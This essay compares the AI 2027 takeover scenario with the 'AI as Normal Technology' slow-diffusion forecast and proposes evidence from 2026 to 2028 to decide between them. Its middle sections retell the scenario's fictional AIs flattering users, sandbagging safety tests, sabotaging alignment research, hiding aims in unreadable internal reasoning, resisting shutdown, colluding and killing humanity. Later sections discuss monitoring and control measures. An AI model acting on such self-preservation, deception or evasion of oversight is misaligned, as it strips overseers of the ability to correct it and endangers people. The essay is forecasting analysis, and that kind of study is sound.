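# What evidence from 2026 to 2028 can settle between AI takeover and slow-diffusion forecasts

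## Two forecasts that agreed about the near term until late 2026

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do over the next few years fall roughly into two families. Fast-takeover forecasters expect AI to automate the research that improves AI, become superhuman within a few years, and quite possibly take control from humans. Slow-diffusion forecasters expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. They think the pace depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, including the reorganisation of work that use requires. The main text of each family appeared in April 2025.

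*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the fast-takeover forecast, is a scenario written as a story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, left the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario, according to his co-author Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The other authors were Eli Lifland, who leads the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting programme, Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. They first wrote a "race" ending, in which the AIs end up in control, and then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland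 and Kokotajlo (2026) recall putting a lot of effort into making the predictions concrete and falsifiable. The authors chose the year in the title as the single most likely one for AI to reach general human ability, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer science professor, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, wrote the slow-diffusion text, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The two had earlier written *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a critique of AI hype. They offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They base the prediction on separating stages that people often run together. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn the methods into products. People and organisations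 then decide whether to adopt the products, and rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so transformation will take decades. They also argue that drastic interventions against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, which is one reason it matters how soon anyone can tell whether it is.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they renamed after the essay, that AI's impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". In the same post, they called the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 sketch of the years up to 2026 "eerily accurate", but said his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction, a point Kokotajlo conceded.

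### The search for a near-term disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half closed-door meeting on the automation of AI research, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Larsen and Kapoor both attended. Their views are far apart, but when they and others looked for near-term points on which they strongly disagreed, they were surprised to find none.

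Part of the explanation lies in the different pictures of research that people brought with them. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's account of the workshop, describe four:

- AI takes over a growing share of the research, and the gain in productivity compounds from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more.
- AI takes over a growing share, but the extra research buys too little new capability to keep the loop going, and progress fizzles.
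- AI speeds up coding and experiments but cannot do some other part of the work, and that part sets the pace. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.
- The work itself expands, because people keep finding that progress needs new contributions which AI cannot yet make.

All four pictures begin the same way, with AI doing more of the research each year and a modest gain in speed. Someone who holds the first picture can therefore make nearly the same predictions for the next year or two as someone who holds the third.

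Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then got the two camps to write down what they agreed on. He wrote the first draft, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it with him until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The agreement depends largely on the term "strong AGI", which means AI systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until such systems exist. When AI takes over one task, people move to another, and when it takes over part of the research process, some other part becomes the bottleneck. They also agreed that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a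 decade, the result will not be normal at all, and the normal-technology view, which its two proponents describe as a worldview, will have failed or lost its use.

The forecasters expected most benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies score their models, to saturate within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. They thought it possible that this would happen by 2027 or 2028 for every capability benchmark in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They were much less confident about errands. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but will not send the customer to London by accident, whereas an AI might get lost in the website, fail to book anything, and then lie that it had finished.

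Both groups of forecasters thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and they expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. This was a close call for the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose median dates for strong AGI were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Seven months earlier, when the scenario was published, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031.

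The two sides agreed less than it appears. Several of the sentences they signed concern what is possible or what would not surprise anyone, so someone who gives an event a 30% chance can sign alongside someone who gives it 90%. The signatories also interpret the same events differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are meant to represent, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and it treats some benchmarks, such as the research-engineering test RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. It expected someone to fix failures like the flight-booking one plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

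The two forecasts stopped agreeing about the near term in November 2026, when the *AI 2027* team's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The slow-diffusion forecast does not expect such AI anytime soon, so observations from 2027 and 2028 can distinguish between the two forecasts, which observations from 2025 could not do.

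### What makes an observation a test

An observation helps to choose between two forecasts only if one of them made it more probable than the other did. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the observation if the first forecast is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. At a ratio of 1 the observation is useless for the choice, however impressive it may be in itself. To apply the ratio, express a belief as odds and multiply:

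odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives the fast forecast a 25% chance and the slow forecast 75%, which is odds of 1 to 3. An event with a probability of 0.6 under the fast forecast and 0.1 under the slow one has a ratio of 6. If it happens, the odds become 6 to 3, and the reader should now give the fast forecast 67%. Benchmark saturation might have a probability of 0.9 under the fast forecast and 0.8 under the slow one. That ratio is 1.125, so seeing benchmarks saturate would move the reader only from 25% to 27%. These probabilities are illustrative, but the second pair roughly reflects what both sides signed in 2025.

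| Observation | Probability if fast is right | Probability if slow is right | Likelihood ratio | Belief in fast forecast, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 67% |
| The event does not happen | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 13% |
| Benchmarks saturate | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 27% |
| Benchmarks do not saturate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14% |

As the table shows, an event's failure to happen is also evidence. Benchmark saturation would hardly help a reader choose between the forecasts, but its absence would count noticeably against the fast forecast, which depends on it more heavily. Below, a "signpost" is an observable figure or event, with a date, that one side expects more strongly than the other.

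Several signposts together can shift the odds a lot. Two events with a likelihood ratio of 6 each would move the same reader from odds of 1:3 to 12:1, or 92%, if the events are independent, meaning that the first does not make the second more likely under either forecast. Measures of AI are seldom independent. A model that does well on one set of coding problems usually does well on the next, so ten rising benchmark curves are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

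Setting the probabilities before the event is harder. Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to use evidence to decide in advance between the two clusters of views, because people in each cluster hold assumptions that let them explain contrary observations away. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software around the model and predict a quick recovery. When AI automates more research tasks, the sceptic can reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that the next obstacle is now closer. Such replies are easy to make without a date, but "better tools will fix it" becomes a signpost that can be checked if someone adds "by the end of 2027".

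Forecasters sometimes say in advance, and fairly, that an observation will not count as evidence. Narayanan, commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much research work the company's models do, predicted that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no discontinuity. AI would do whatever people can specify as a task, and people would do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. If so, the share of tasks that AI performs is weak evidence for choosing between the forecasts, since it could approach 100% under either one.

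The fast forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow development, a missed date is weak evidence against the forecast.

### The measures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer distinguish better models from good ones. To address this, it created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it says combines 41 benchmarks into one score. The method resembles the statistics behind standardised exams. Epoch AI explains that a model ranks as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as harder if capable models do badly on it. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks,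 the index can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the growth of the best score at about 15 points a year. As with IQ, modelling choices fix the size of a point, and ten points near the top of the scale may not represent the same difference in ability as ten points lower down. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, most of AECI's tests have clear goals and checkable results, so the score reflects tidy tasks better than messy ones.

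METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, however long the model itself takes. A 50% success rate is far below what an employer would accept. The horizon has grown along a fairly steady trend, which makes it useful for forecasting. But the AI Futures Project sees "huge weaknesses" in relying on it: nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend should bend upwards.

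Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies workers' output on a given kind of work. A programmer with a coding uplift of 2 does twice as much coding as they would without AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates "uplift minus 1" and tracks how long it takes to double.

The pace of progress is the rate at which AI capabilities improve, relative to an earlier period. If the best ECI score used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, the pace is 2. People often confuse this with uplift, and the difference is large. Suppose coding takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it four times as fast, a coding uplift of 4. Work that used to take one month now takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of a month, so the team's output rises 1.6-fold. Even if coding took no time, output would only double. Progress may also speed up less than researchers' output does,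 because experiments need computing power, which AI help with coding does not supply. This is why Lifland and colleagues regard a pace of 1.7 as a much bigger deal than employees who are 1.7 times as productive.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, set out the project's first milestones on the way to superintelligence. The project has since revised them, and three are relevant here.

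According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company does not have to lay anyone off. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an AC corresponds to a coding uplift of about 20.

AI systems reach the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone when a company would rather rely on them alone for research as a whole than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This takes judgement that coding does not require, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. The November 2026 forecast placed SAR in 2027.

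Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in law, medicine and management as well as machine learning. Lifland and colleagues describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. It is close to what the joint essay calls strong AGI.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that builds its more capable successors. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. The *Takeoff Forecast* attributes takeoff mainly to software improvements, because better algorithms can go into the next training run almost at once, whereas better chip designs take a long time to reach mass production.

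AC and SAR each depend on a choice no company will actually face, between keeping its engineers and keeping its AI. Outsiders, and to some extent insiders, will have to infer when the milestones are reached from uplift, the pace of progress and how much work staff hand over. Two honest observers could therefore date the same milestone a year apart.

### Three classes of premise

Both forecasts depend on a chain of premises, and an observation usually bears on one of them. Tadepalli (2026) makes this point in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* about the evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. That evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but people who expect slow progress mostly doubt a later step, from SAR to TED-AI. This step may require data from fields outside AI that no amount of AI research can supply. Tadepalli argues that the new evidence gives people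 who already expected a ceiling there no reason to change their minds.

If the fast forecast needs two independent premises, each with a probability of 50%, its own probability is 25%, the same starting point as in the example above. Evidence that raises the first premise to 90% raises the forecast to 45%. Evidence for the first premise alone can never raise the forecast above 50%, because the second premise is still at 50%. A reader who concludes from "AI research is speeding up" that "superintelligence is coming" has treated the second premise as certain. Dismissing the speed-up altogether is also a mistake, because the first premise was in doubt and evidence for it makes the forecast more likely.

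It therefore makes sense to consider the premises separately and sort them by how well evidence can test them. A premise is testable by 2028 if we will probably have, by the end of that year, observations that are clearly more likely if the premise is true than if it is false, or the reverse. For example, it is easy to test whether investment in computing power keeps growing, because companies report their spending every quarter.

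A premise is partly testable if the evidence covers only part of it or has a serious defect. Much of what people would like to know about automated AI research is partly testable in this sense. Toner and colleagues observe that benchmarks can give early warning but do not reflect real working conditions. AI companies' internal figures do reflect those conditions, but they may arrive late, and the companies have commercial reasons to withhold them or publish only the flattering ones.

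A premise can't be tested until late if both sides expect to see much the same things until shortly before the event. One such premise is whether people could keep control of AI far more capable than themselves, because no such AI exists to examine. Even the automation of research is hard to test early at its highest levels. Toner and colleagues rank research work from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy and leadership, and they warn that little data on the highest levels may appear until shortly before AI can do everything.

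## The case for a fast takeover and what it predicts for 2026 to 2028

The argument of *AI 2027* and its supplements comes down to eight premises:

1. Investment and computing power keep growing fast.
2. AI agents automate coding.
3. Automated coding, and later automated research judgement, speed up AI research.
4. Research speeds up faster than the remaining problems get harder.
5. One or two companies lead.
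6. Training does not reliably give an AI the aims its developers intended.
7. A misaligned AI, meaning one with other aims, hides them until it can win.
8. Superhuman ability turns quickly into power in the real world.

Premises 1 to 4 lead to superhuman AI, and premises 5 to 8 lead from there to a takeover. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence by 2030 and still expect people to stay in charge, for example because they think training works. Even if each premise is likely, all eight together may not be. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all eight only a 17% chance.

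### Computing power and coding

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, the most widely used Nvidia chip in 2024. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Better chips would multiply the stock by 1.35 a year, and higher production would multiply it by 1.65. The leading company's share would also rise to 15–20%, so its own supply would grow about 40-fold in the three years to December 2027. World spending on AI datacentres would rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027.

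In the story, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so it still depends on investors. Dean projects that the leading company's revenue will roughly triple each year. He considers his forecasts of chip supply fairly independent of the story, but his revenue and cost figures assume the story's rapid progress. If AI capabilities fall short of expectations, some of the money for the next datacentres may not arrive.

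The scenario's first big milestone is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI agent that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and that the company can run in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. OpenBrain reaches this milestone in March 2027 with a model called Agent-3.

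The early date rests largely on METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings away, which would take until 2031 at a steady rate. But a skill that is enough for a one-month project may carry over easily to a two-month one, so later doublings could come faster. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches ten years in April 2028. Lifland gave the steady and accelerating trends a 45% chance each.

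Jurkovic thought that a horizon of six weeks would be enough. That takes only ten doublings, which the accelerating trend would complete in August 2027. Together, the required horizon and the shape of the trend change the date by almost four years. This doesn't account for AI speeding up its own development or for the time it takes to make a capable coder fast and cheap.

### From faster coding to superintelligence

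Kokotajlo and colleagues track the speed of research with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. It climbs to 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

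The forecast attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which grows no faster than before. A multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress therefore speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

The multiplier also rises far less than coding speed does. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* supposes that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but estimates that research as a whole goes only about five times as fast, since people still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Raising the multiplier further requires good judgement in choosing experiments, which researchers call taste. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI has the taste of a scientist at the company's 25th percentile in January 2027. By September 2027 its successor, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies of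 it think about 50 times as fast as people. The multiplier is still only 50, because the copies run short of computing power for experiments.

Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. To allow for this, the *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long each step would take if humans did all the work with a fixed supply of computing power, and then how much time AI would save.

| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027* | Estimated multiplier | Median time to next milestone without AI help |
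|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The medians for the three steps add up to 118 years of human research. If the multiplier stayed at 5, that work would take almost 24 years. In the forecast, it takes about one year because the multiplier grows 400-fold. So a reader who accepts that AI will automate coding, and doubts only that the multiplier will keep growing, would expect the three steps to take decades.

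The evidence for this premise is thin, and the forecast, by its own account, relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Its 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Who leads, and what the AI is after

OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it at the start of the story. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's best model. DeepCent is only two months behind by August and three months behind in November. When AI makes algorithmic research 25 times faster, two months of research are equivalent to more than four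 years at the ordinary pace, so even a short lead could matter a great deal. Because the lead is so short, OpenBrain's leaders fear that any pause would let China overtake them.

The case doesn't depend on one company being far ahead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, notes that several companies were competing for first place in early 2026, and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their few smartest AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. A second lab offers no protection if its AI is also misaligned, as DeepCent's is in *AI 2027*.

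The misalignment comes from ordinary training. OpenBrain writes a document of goals and rules and trains its models to follow it, but cannot check whether the models have adopted those goals and rules or only learned to appear as if they have. Graders can recognise a dishonest answer to a well-defined machine-learning problem, but on questions that are harder to check they reward whatever looks honest. Agent-2, the model of January 2027, is mostly aligned but flatters its users. Agent-3 is honest only about what its trainers can verify. Agent-4, which has had far more training on long and difficult tasks, ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down.

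In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland put the chance of that particular kind of goal at perhaps 10% or 20%. The premise is more probable because it requires only that an AI have any strong aim that conflicts with human control.

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model as long as it looks reliable. It does its work and sabotages only the small part of safety research that might expose it. It can hide its plans partly because OpenBrain's models switched in March 2027 from reasoning in text to passing themselves long lists of numbers, which carry far more information but which nobody can read directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected this method to become worthwhile by April 2027. They add that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the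 story becomes more optimistic. Whether leading models still reason in readable text in 2027 and 2028 is therefore evidence on whether AIs could hide their plans, which is otherwise very hard to test early.

### The two endings

OpenBrain's safety team notices that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do them badly. Other tests suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover, but none of this is proof. In October 2027 someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and government officials meets to decide what to do.

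In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and military leaders. In 2028 it directs the construction of factories in special economic zones, and by December the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree, under cover of a peace treaty, to merge into a single successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs wait so long because they are in no hurry and want to be nearly certain they can survive without people.

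In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies and shuts it down. It then builds models that reason in readable English. Superintelligence still arrives in the spring of 2028, but it obeys a small committee of executives and officials. Lifland said he and his coauthors also tried to write a good ending with a slowdown of more than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. In the published ending, people survive partly by luck, because a few months happen to be enough to solve the problem, though nobody can be sure of that at the time.

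### Dates and caveats

Almost every event in the scenario has a date before 2029, but outsiders could check only some of the premises before superhuman AI exists.

| Premise | Dated prediction in *AI 2027* or its supplements | When evidence could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows | 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027 | Before superhuman AI |
| Agents automate coding | March 2027 | Before superhuman AI |
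| AI speeds up research | Multiplier of 10 by June 2027 | Before superhuman AI, mostly inside companies |
| Speed-up outruns difficulty | Nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Early signs before, the rest during takeoff |
| One or two companies lead | China two to three months behind in late 2027 | Before superhuman AI |
| Training misses its aims | Agent-3 in spring 2027, Agent-4 in September | Partly before, in weaker models |
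| The AI hides its aims | From September 2027 | After superhuman AI |
| Ability becomes power | 2028 to mid-2030 | After superhuman AI |

The predicted dates for concealment and takeover depend on the earlier dates. If AI automates coding in 2029 rather than 2027, there could be no direct evidence about concealment or takeover by the end of 2028, and this absence would not weaken the argument's claims about them.

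Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. The 2027 portion gives roughly their median guess for how fast AI will go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, but they think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

The start date matters less to the forecast than the title AI 2027 suggests. Kokotajlo's median for AI of this kind was 2027 when work on the scenario began. It had moved later by publication, but changing the date would have meant rewriting much of the story. For the superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic gave medians of 2030 and 2028 respectively, and a group of professional forecasters gave 2033. A year can be among the most likely and still fall well before the median if the remaining probability is spread over decades.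 Measured progress has since run at about 65% of the scenario's pace by Lifland and Kokotajlo's first count, and about 75% by their July 2026 update.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their models that neither governments nor AI companies would slow development, but the medians above also allow for outside influences such as geopolitics. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts leave out any deliberate slowdown, such as a rule that makes companies wait between models.

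### Why a takeover would not need AI to spread through the economy first

In *AI 2027*, nearly everything that matters before superintelligence happens inside one company, OpenBrain. It keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research, and outside the company only China's spies and a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain offers the public nothing stronger than Agent-1 until July 2027, when it releases a smaller version of Agent-3. By then its research multiplier has already reached 10, without any hospital, bank or law firm having to reorganise its work.

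OpenBrain needs chips, electricity and money from outside, so customers matter mainly as a source of revenue and as a reason for investors to pay for more datacentres. Dean expects the leading company to shift computing power from customers to research during 2027, with about 35% going to experiments, 20% to generating training data and 5–10% to running the AI researchers.

The scenario includes a good deal of slow diffusion. Personal assistants struggle to find users in 2025, and bureaucracy delays the Pentagon's use of AI in late 2026. So slow adoption in 2026 and 2027 is weak evidence against a fast takeover, unless revenue falls so far short that datacentre construction stalls. Figures on coding and research inside the leading companies test the forecast much more directly.

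AI would have to spread through the economy before it could dispose of people, because until then it would need them to run its power stations and make its chips. The authors expect superintelligence to organise this itself, designing the robots and instructing human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, in zones where governments have waived the usual rules. They cite the conversion of car factories to make tanks and planes in the Second World War as a precedent, and note that a car factory today takes less than a year to produce about its own weight in cars. From this they infer that a robot economy could double in about a year or less, compared with about twenty years for today's economy. However, neither comparison involves a factory that builds all of its own machines, materials and power supply. Even on these assumptions, the AIs would still need people for two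 and a half years after superintelligence arrives.

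## The case for slow diffusion or effective defence and what it predicts

In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They say many steps separate a rise in capability from an effect on society, and people can intervene at each one. They therefore disagree with the focus of *AI 2027*, in which the decisive events happen inside one company before most people have used the AI involved. Other critics accept the scenario's fast progress but doubt the takeover, because the people under attack would have powerful AI too.

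### From methods to a changed economy

The stages in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay are invention (of methods), innovation (in products), adoption and diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gave each resulting stage its own measure and speed limits.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
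| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | AI code editor | Uplift studies | Products need reliability as well as capability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Adding AI researchers, human or artificial, may therefore not produce a proportional increase in progress on methods. But the slow-diffusion thesis doesn't depend on this limit, because the later stages would take time however fast methods improved.

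To turn a method into a product, developers have to build everything the method leaves out. Social media recommendation systems use general machine-learning models, but they can also contain around a million lines of code for business rules, the interface and so on. Coding agents have since made such code much quicker to write, but real-world feedback is harder to speed up. As the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra put the argument to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers have to wait for a product to fail in use before they can learn from the failures, and people may not want the product tested on them in the meantime. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes one such failure, in which Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

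Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the feedback loop between using AI and improving it is always slow where mistakes can kill, and often slow elsewhere. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, and privacy worries keep firms from sharing the rest, so AI may have to learn the work separately in each sector or even each firm. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies probably won't let AI developers scale those up quickly.

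Electricity is their main precedent for the last stage. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, that factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from it. Owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came when they redesigned the factory and the way people worked in it.

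Unlike electricity, a new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of users at once. The two authors first dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but the AI as Normal Technology guide concedes that this immediate access is a real cause of it. People got the internet more gradually, as computers became cheaper. The authors think immediate access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because access is just one of many steps and organisations take a long time to change. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

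The precedent is good evidence about how long people take to reorganise their own work. It is weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, because superintelligence in that scenario designs the new factories and tells the workers what to do, and no earlier technology could plan its own adoption.

### The work that people keep

Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and being accountable for it. He estimates that the middle layer was perhaps a third of the work before AI began to shrink it. Even if AI made that third instantaneous, an engineer's output would rise by at most 50%. He thinks the other two layers may be growing as code gets easier to produce.

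This ceiling exists only as long as people decide and deliver. Narayanan expects them to keep the work that is hard to specify, such as figuring out what to do next. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he says people are unlikely to leave such work to AI "because of unknown unknowns".

That prediction is more about what people will choose to delegate than about what AI can do. A company that finds its AI better than its managers at choosing projects might let the AI choose them, especially if its competitors already do. So the relevant evidence from 2026 to 2028 is how often organisations let AI set its own tasks and act on the results without review, and higher scores on coding tests are weak evidence of that.

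### Control without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. The usual worry is that capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who hold the superintelligence view tend to think capable AI will unavoidably gain power, so they try to make sure that a very powerful AI has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AI from gaining power.

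They would do this mostly with tools that engineers already use. A company can audit a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards. It can give the system access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege, and make its actions reversible. Circuit breakers can stop the system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can oversee the more capable ones. Their plan avoids having a person approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them, or the company would lose out to a less careful competitor.

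The same competitive pressure could weaken the safeguards they do favour. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 wide access because restricting it would slow the research, and least privilege doesn't protect against a company that has decided its AI needs that access. In his keynote, Narayanan proposed answering this kind of worry with policy rather than engineering. He said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the systems were aligned, and that people should use policy to prevent it.

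The case for control also depends on AI not being much more capable than people who have AI to help them. In chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They gave no date for either prediction.

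Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that human ability comes from training and tools, including AI, and that better AI will often improve human performance too. Their prediction is hard to test if the humans may use the best AI available at the time. A cleaner test would compare an AI working alone with a skilled person using the same AI. If the person added nothing, as in chess, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about forecasting.

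### The reservation about self-improvement

The 2025 guide says that its account would apply even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, since better technical design can't remove limits that lie outside the system. A footnote adds that the account is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement (RSI). By July 2026, Narayanan had included this reservation in the first claim of his keynote, that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through RSI.

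Narayanan still wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company that announced it might mean only that an AI had generated many small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, which he compared to tuning methods that researchers have had for years. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who contribute ideas to AI. He expected early RSI to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency.

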